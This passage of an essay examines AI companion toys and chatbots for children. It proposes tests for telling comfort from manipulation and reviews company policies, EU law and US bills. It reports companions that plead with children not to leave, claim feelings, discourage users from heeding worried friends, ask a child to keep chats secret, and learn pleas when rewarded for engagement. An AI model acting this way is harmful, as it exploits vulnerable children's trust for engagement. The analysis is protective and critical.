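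Researchers reasonably defend simulations on the grounds that the alternative is to experiment on children. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* mentions the difficulty of involving young people directly, especially those in vulnerable circumstances. No ethics committee should approve an experiment that tests whether grieving five-year-olds stay up when pleaded with. Simulations can at least reveal bad replies before a toy is sold, even if a good score doesn't prove that the toy is safe.

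Akbulut and colleagues defend counting cues on similar grounds. They argue that a developer can measure what a model says before releasing it, and that attempts to manipulate people can be wrong even if they fail. They accept that their experiments involved no real harm, used only text and concerned one person at a time. They name companionship and the exploitation of vulnerable people as subjects for later work. De Freitas and colleagues also want research on adolescents and on people who receive such replies repeatedly in everyday life.

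Some research with real children is both possible and harmless. Interviewers can ask children what chatbots are for, and the review of research on young people reports that children thought chatbots unsuitable for situations that need human emotional support. Researchers can also follow children who already own talking toys. Jayathilake and Ma call for studies of this kind to find out whether emotional dependence fades or deepens as children grow. However, *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) notes that chatbots can change substantially while a research team is still collecting its data, so a two-year study might describe a toy that no longer talks the same way.

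## Tests for telling comfort from manipulation

Studies that follow children for years will come too late to help the girl. She can't judge the rabbit's motives herself, so someone else needs a way to tell which of its replies are comforting and which are manipulative. Companies and lawmakers have already written rules that resemble five possible tests. These concern what the company gains, what a caring adult would think of the method, how easily the child can stop, how months of use affect her, and whether the reply takes advantage of her age. All five tests give wrong answers in some cases, but most of these mistakes can be fixed.

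### Interest

A reply passes if the toy would still have given it if the company that runs the product (the operator) earned nothing from a longer conversation.

In a similar promise, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company intends to optimise its models' replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Outsiders can't see a company's intentions, and a lot depends on who decides what is beneficial. An hour of help with fractions might be beneficial and a third song at bedtime probably isn't, but a company that sells songs could argue that it is.

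The interest test works well when software has chosen the words, because it doesn't require deciding what anyone intended. A plea fails the test if an automatic trial picked it for making chats longer.

A company could estimate what a toy would have said under a different business model by training two versions of the model, rewarding only one for longer conversations, and giving both the same 1,000 goodbyes. If the rewarded version pleads 60 times and the other 10 times, the reward accounts for about 50 of the 60 pleas.

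The other ten show where the test goes wrong. A language model may plead simply because lonely toys in children's stories do. Those pleas would pass the test, although they are just as bad for the girl. The test can also reject a good reply, such as a lullaby that a company includes only because families who like it renew their subscriptions.

One fix is to treat failing the test as a reason to look more closely, and to require the company to show how the reply benefits the child. The wording should also cover short conversations, because a company can profit from a brief chat that advertises another toy. A better question is whether the toy would say the same thing if the company's only gain were that the child was well served.

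### Disclosure to a guardian

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), a long statement of the character it wants them to have. The document describes it as a "red flag for manipulation" if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't feel comfortable sharing, or in a way it expects the person to be upset to find out about. The test for reliance is similar. People may rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection", such as asking for computer code without wanting to learn to write it.

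Both passages assume a user who can reflect. An adult who learns that an app uses guilt to keep her talking can get angry. But if the rabbit told the girl, "I said I'd be lonely so that you would stay," she might take that as another reason to stay. She might also happily endorse relying on the rabbit every night.

In this version of the test, a guardian can do the reflecting for the child. A method passes if a competent adult who cares for the child would accept it after the company explained what the toy says, why the toy says it and what effect the company expects. Most fathers would accept "It sings a counting song because that helps tired children settle," but few would accept "It says it will be lonely because children then talk for longer."

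Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) offers vulnerable users some protection that doesn't depend on reflection. It tells Claude to be more careful when a business warns that users may be emotionally vulnerable. Whatever the business instructs, Claude should by default not manipulate users psychologically against their own interests, for instance by "exploiting emotions". A toy company that built its rabbit on Claude therefore couldn't simply order the rabbit to plead.

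The guardian test gets harder to apply as children grow up, and it can fail badly in an unsafe home. Suppose a thirteen-year-old girl tells a chatbot that her stepfather hits her, and it suggests talking to the school nurse. The reply is right, but her stepfather would object to it. His objection doesn't count because he isn't a competent adult who cares for her, but a product that sends transcripts home has no way to distinguish him from one who does.

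In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, Ambrose (2026) accepts that parents often have a legitimate safety interest in seeing what their children write. But she warns that making companies collect the logs endangers children whose parents don't have their interests at heart, and leaves older teenagers less room to explore questions about their health, relationships or sexuality in private.

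Parents and psychologists disagree about how much a parent should see. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports on 26 interviews. In the main study, eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology read extracts from Character.AI conversations donated by users aged 13 to 21.

Parents tended to react to single events, such as one mention of suicide or some flirting, while the experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence. Many parents wanted alerts about sex, drugs and bullying as well as emergencies, and one wanted them for "even the most minor conversation". The experts mostly wanted to involve parents only in a crisis. One thought no teenager would willingly use a platform that logged everything for their parents, and others pointed out that some parents overreact or don't know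 how to help.

The sample was small, and all the parents had children aged 13 to 21, so the study is weak evidence about five-year-olds. But it suggests a way to fix the guardian test, because the disagreement was about who should see a child's conversations, and the test only requires the company to explain its methods. A company could publish what its toy does when a child says goodbye, and how often, without showing anyone what a particular child said.

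Parents could also reasonably listen to a five-year-old's chats. For a fifteen-year-old, alerts about serious danger may be enough, and they should go to someone else if the parent may be the danger. Explaining the method to several caring adults instead of one would also help, because some loving parents would approve of telling a child that the police will come. A chatbot has already failed the test if it asks a child to keep their conversation secret from every adult, as one did in an extract that a participant compared to grooming.

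### Leaving

An outsider can check how a toy responds to a goodbye without knowing the company's motives or the child's feelings. A reply fails the leaving test if it makes stopping harder for the child than a plain "Good night" would. Research on farewell tactics in companion apps measured almost exactly this in adults.

A toy can make leaving harder even if it doesn't object at bedtime. Ambrose gives the example of a companion that becomes "sad" or "emotionally distant" when a user doesn't log in every day. A toy rabbit could say good night politely and then sulk in the morning. Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* reports that when testers said their real friends were worried about how much they used a companion, the companion discouraged them from listening to those friends. So the test should cover whether a child can skip a day or give up the product, as well as whether she can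 end tonight's chat.

The plea fails this test, and the reply that sends the girl to her father passes it. The song is harder to judge, because "Now you do number four" gives her a reason to stay for another line. Parents do the same when they begin a bedtime story, and few people would call that manipulation. The song seems to pass because it is short and the toy doesn't start another when it ends.

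Following the test is dangerous when a child shouldn't leave. Suppose a seven-year-old boy tells a chatbot at ten at night that he is going out to look for his mother. Replying only "Good night" could put him in danger. A sensible adult would say, "Wait, stay indoors and tell me who else is at home," and keep him talking until somebody came.

Anthropic requires Claude always to refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, but a boy of seven may not manage to ring anyone. An exception for danger should therefore allow the chatbot to keep him talking, on three conditions:

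- Leaving would put the child in serious danger.
- The chatbot tells him the truth about why he should stay.
- It tries to bring in a person, and stops when that person arrives.

A company could abuse this exception by treating every sad child as a child in danger, so it should record each use. If a toy uses the emergency exception at one bedtime in ten, the exception has most likely become a way to prolong conversations.

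### Growth

To judge a habit, such as a toy saying "I'm always here for you" every night, we need to look at its effects over months. A toy's way of comforting passes the strict form of the growth test only if repeated use leaves the child better able to calm herself and to turn to people.

Several developers' rules favor support that encourages relationships with other people. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments for users aged 13 to 17, including promoting "real-world support" by encouraging offline relationships. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. The experts Yu and colleagues interviewed held a similar view, and worried most when hours with a companion began to replace friends, school and hobbies.

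If the girl later sings the sheep song to herself, that suggests the song was comfort. "I'm always here for you" looks more like manipulation if, after a few months, she tells the rabbit about her troubles and no longer tells her father.

Children get better at calming themselves as they grow, so a toy doesn't pass the test just because the children who have it improve. Suppose that over six months the share of nights on which children settle by themselves rises from 40% to 55% among those with the toy, and from 40% to 60% among similar children without one. The toy may have held the first group back by five percentage points.

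The strict form is too demanding for some children. A girl who is dying in hospital and frightened at night should have comfort whether or not she learns anything from it. A cold response could also pass the test. If a toy ignored a child's crying, she might learn to cry less and look as if she had learned to calm herself.

Sending children to other people can go too far as well. Askell and Carlsmith warn against training a model to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, because it might learn that it is the kind of entity that "cares more about covering myself" than about the person it's talking to. A rabbit that answered every sad remark with "Go and tell your dad" would encourage the girl to turn to people, but she might reasonably conclude that it wasn't listening.

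A more sensible version of the test would require that the reply help the child tonight, and that regular use not leave her less able to cope or less inclined to talk to people than she would be without it. It would allow comfort that teaches nothing. The test is still the slowest and most expensive of the five, and a company may have changed the toy's model before the results are in.

### Exploiting age

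The European Union's AI Act contains a test that is already law. Article 5(1)(b), which Wiggin, a British law firm, quotes at length, prohibits a practice that meets four conditions:

- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system exploits a person's or group's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation".
- Its objective or its effect is "materially distorting" how a person behaves.
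- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

*Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a system is illegal under this article only if it meets all the conditions. The words "or its effect" matter for toys because they mean a company can break the rule without intending to. The company couldn't excuse the rabbit by showing that the model had learned to plead without being instructed to.

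The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which help courts and companies interpret the ban, include the example of an AI toy that encourages children to complete increasingly risky challenges. The test clearly gives the right answer in this case, because a five-year-old can't judge how badly she could hurt herself by jumping off a wardrobe, and the toy uses that to get her to jump.

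The guidelines also limit the ban. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's summary, notes that AI toys, games and learning applications that generally benefit children fall outside it. The ban also covers only distortion that goes beyond "lawful persuasion", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. These limits are necessary because nearly everything that soothes a five-year-old works partly because of her age.

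Requiring significant harm gives the wrong answer when the rabbit pleads only once. "I'll be lonely without you" exploits the girl's age and changes what she does, but a court is unlikely to call three minutes of lost sleep significant harm. She still has a complaint, because the rabbit deceived and used her.

Looking at the whole habit partly fixes this. In *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal*, the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation welcomes the guidelines' recognition of harm that accumulates over time. The guidelines also mention emotional dependency on chatbots and apply the protection for age to everyone under 18. If a toy's pleas keep a child awake for an extra 20 minutes on 300 nights a year, she loses 100 hours of sleep, which a court could well consider significant.

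A stricter fix would drop the harm condition for young children, as European advertising law does when it bans direct appeals to children to buy things. The test would then need another way to allow lullabies. One solution would be to rule out a reply that works because of the child's age unless it is plausibly for her benefit.

### Which tests the current rules use

OpenAI's rules for young users now go further than its commitments of December 2025. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. This version should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. It reminds teenagers to take breaks, and parents who link their accounts can set quiet hours.

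OpenAI's rules therefore use the growth and leaving tests, and a narrow form of disclosure to guardians. Parents get alerts only in certain high-risk situations, with limited detail, which is closer to what Yu and colleagues' experts wanted than to what the parents wanted. The rule against implying feelings would forbid the rabbit's plea, and anyone can check for violations by reading a transcript. But the rules are for teenagers using ChatGPT and don't cover how to talk to a five-year-old, although the American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft, urges developers to be more protective with younger users.

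California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, refer them to crisis services, and report each year how often they made these referrals. They must also remind minors every three hours to take a break. This is a weak form of the leaving test, because the girl should be asleep long before the first reminder.

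Newer rules and proposals use different tests. Ambrose reports nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026, and several in Congress. This table covers the main rules, with the federal bills as they stood that month.

| Rule | Status | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rules for teenagers | In use | Leaving and growth, with disclosure in emergencies |
| Anthropic's constitution | In use | Disclosure, but to the user, and growth |
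| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | In force | Exploiting age |
| California's SB 243 | In force | Leaving |
| CHATBOT Act | Introduced in the US Senate | Disclosure and leaving |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Introduced in the US Senate | Interest |
| KIDS Act | Passed by the House | Closest to exploiting age |
| GUARD Act | Passed by a Senate committee | None, because it bans companions for minors |

The CHATBOT Act relies most heavily on parents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) lists verifiable parental consent before a minor can open an account, tools for monitoring a child's use, and limits on time and on what the chatbot remembers. The bill would also ban the use of minors' personal data for targeted advertising. EFF, the American digital rights group, objects that the bill imposes one federally prescribed system of monitoring on families who handle AI in very different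 ways. Parents also don't learn from monitoring why a chatbot speaks as it does, which is what the guardian test is for.

The interest test appears mainly in rules about money. The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban all advertising in chatbots used by young people, partly because a model could blend ads into its answers. Colorado's HB 1263 prohibits giving points or rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep users engaged. This rule combines concerns about interest and leaving. The KIDS Act includes a duty for companies to design their services to prevent harm to minors. Ambrose thinks this duty is too vague and will lead companies to remove useful mental health information.

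### The arguments over a ban

Common Sense Media wants no one under 18 to use social AI companions. It mainly argues that the products' purpose is the problem, because companies design them to create attachment and dependency. In its tests, companions often said they were real, had feelings, or did things like eat and sleep. They also supported testers who talked about dropping out of school or moving out without a plan.

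Common Sense Media also cites its own survey, in which 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion and 33% of those users had discussed something serious with one instead of a person. Teenagers aged 13 and 14 were more likely than older ones to trust a companion's advice. However, 80% of users spent more time with real friends than with companions.

Banning companion chatbots for minors has political support. The GUARD Act, which would impose a ban and require age checks, passed the Senate Judiciary Committee 22 to 0, Townhall reports. California came close to a ban with AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harming a child (Rogers, 2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

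Ambrose argues that bans on minors would take away support available at any hour, including from young people who have no trusted adult to talk to or who live where therapists are scarce. Companies would have to check everyone's age, so adults would lose some privacy. Bans may also violate the right to free speech, and children often get around them. She prefers parental controls, a device setting that marks the user as a child, and specific rules for conversations about suicide.

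Her defense of flattery is less convincing. She cites a study in *Science* that found people prefer models that tell them what they want to hear, even when the advice is bad, and concludes that removing flattery would remove much of what users come for. But a preference for bad advice is a reason for concern, particularly with children.

Some proposals lie between a ban and free access. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues that the word "ban" misdescribes strict rules, and compares companion bots to medicines, which companies may sell only after proving them safe and effective. Under such a rule, a toy company would have to run something like the growth test before selling its rabbit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors* proposes that chatbots by default not present themselves as people to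 minors.

The arguments against a ban are much stronger for a lonely sixteen-year-old than for the girl. Her parents buy the toy, so nobody needs to check the ages of other users, and she doesn't need it to look up something she is afraid to ask at home. No trial has shown that a chatbot comforts a five-year-old. It therefore seems reasonable to make companies prove that a companion is good for small children before selling it, and to rely more on specific safeguards for teenagers. A toy rabbit that tells stories and says good night, without claiming to be lonely, might well meet that standard.

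### Applying the tests to the four replies

The table also includes two tests from earlier sections: whether the feeling fits the facts, and whether the girl would approve of the reply once she was older and knew how it worked. The table is based on the assumptions that the toy gives each reply once, that the company earns more from longer use, that the girl's father is a caring parent and that she is in no danger.

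| Test | Naming the feeling | Song | Kind untruth | Plea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Passes | Passes if it stops after one | Passes | Fails |
| Disclosure to a guardian | Passes | Passes | Depends on the family | Fails |
| Leaving | Passes | Doubtful | Passes | Fails |
| Growth, if repeated | Passes | Passes if she learns it | Probably fails | Fails |
| Exploiting age (EU law) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes once, may fail as a habit |
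| Fit | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Later endorsement | Passes | Passes | Uncertain | Fails |

The plea passes under European law because of the harm condition, and a company shouldn't take that as approval. The doubt about the song is equally easy to settle, because a toy that stops after one song keeps the girl with it for only a minute or two.

The kind untruth divides the tests most evenly. It passes the interest and leaving tests because nobody is using the girl and she can go to sleep whenever she likes. It fails the fit test because her relief depends on a false belief. It probably fails the growth test too, since a child who hears that every dead pet is asleep gets no practice in coping with a death. So the speaker is comforting her without taking advantage of her, but in a way that will soon stop working.

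Who tells the story also matters. Askell and Carlsmith hold Claude to a higher standard of honesty than most people, ruling out even white lies such as praising a gift it dislikes. This is partly because Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems kind in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. That reason applies much more to a toy that talks to thousands of children than to a grandfather, who tells the story once and will be there when the hamster doesn't wake up.

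They also discuss a case that resembles the girl's. A person whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done anything differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that things look clearer in hindsight and that the person's grief reflects how much they cared. A five-year-old wouldn't understand the remark about hindsight, but she could understand "You're this sad because you loved him so much," and a toy that can say this has little need to tell her the story about sleep.

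Her father might still ask the company to have the rabbit say that the hamster is sleeping. The story would pass the guardian test but still fail on fit. Askell and Carlsmith allow false statements in role-play, when both sides know they aren't meant literally. But her father's consent doesn't make the story a game for the girl, who may believe every word. It would be better for the rabbit to say, "Ask your dad about that," and let him tell her what he thinks is right.

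A plea to stay is harder to judge when it helps the child. Suppose another five-year-old girl has asthma and must breathe through a mask for ten minutes every afternoon. After seven minutes she wants to take it off, and her toy says, "Don't go yet, I'll be lonely without you." She stays and gets the whole dose.

This plea passes the interest test if the company added it for the treatment and earns nothing from the extra three minutes. Many parents would accept it, and she would probably be glad of it at twelve. It doesn't break the European rule, because it protects her health. But it fails the leaving test, and the exception for danger doesn't clearly cover missing a few minutes of medicine. It also fails the fit test, because she sits still out of pity for a toy that isn't lonely.

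The good result counts strongly in the plea's favour, and a parent who had tried everything else could be forgiven for using it. But the toy could first try saying, "Three more minutes, and the medicine will help you run about," or start a game in which she shows the rabbit how to be brave with a mask, as long as she knows they are pretending. If either works, the plea adds only a false belief, which will outlast the afternoon. A child who has learned that the rabbit is lonely when she takes off her mask will probably think it is lonely when she goes to bed.
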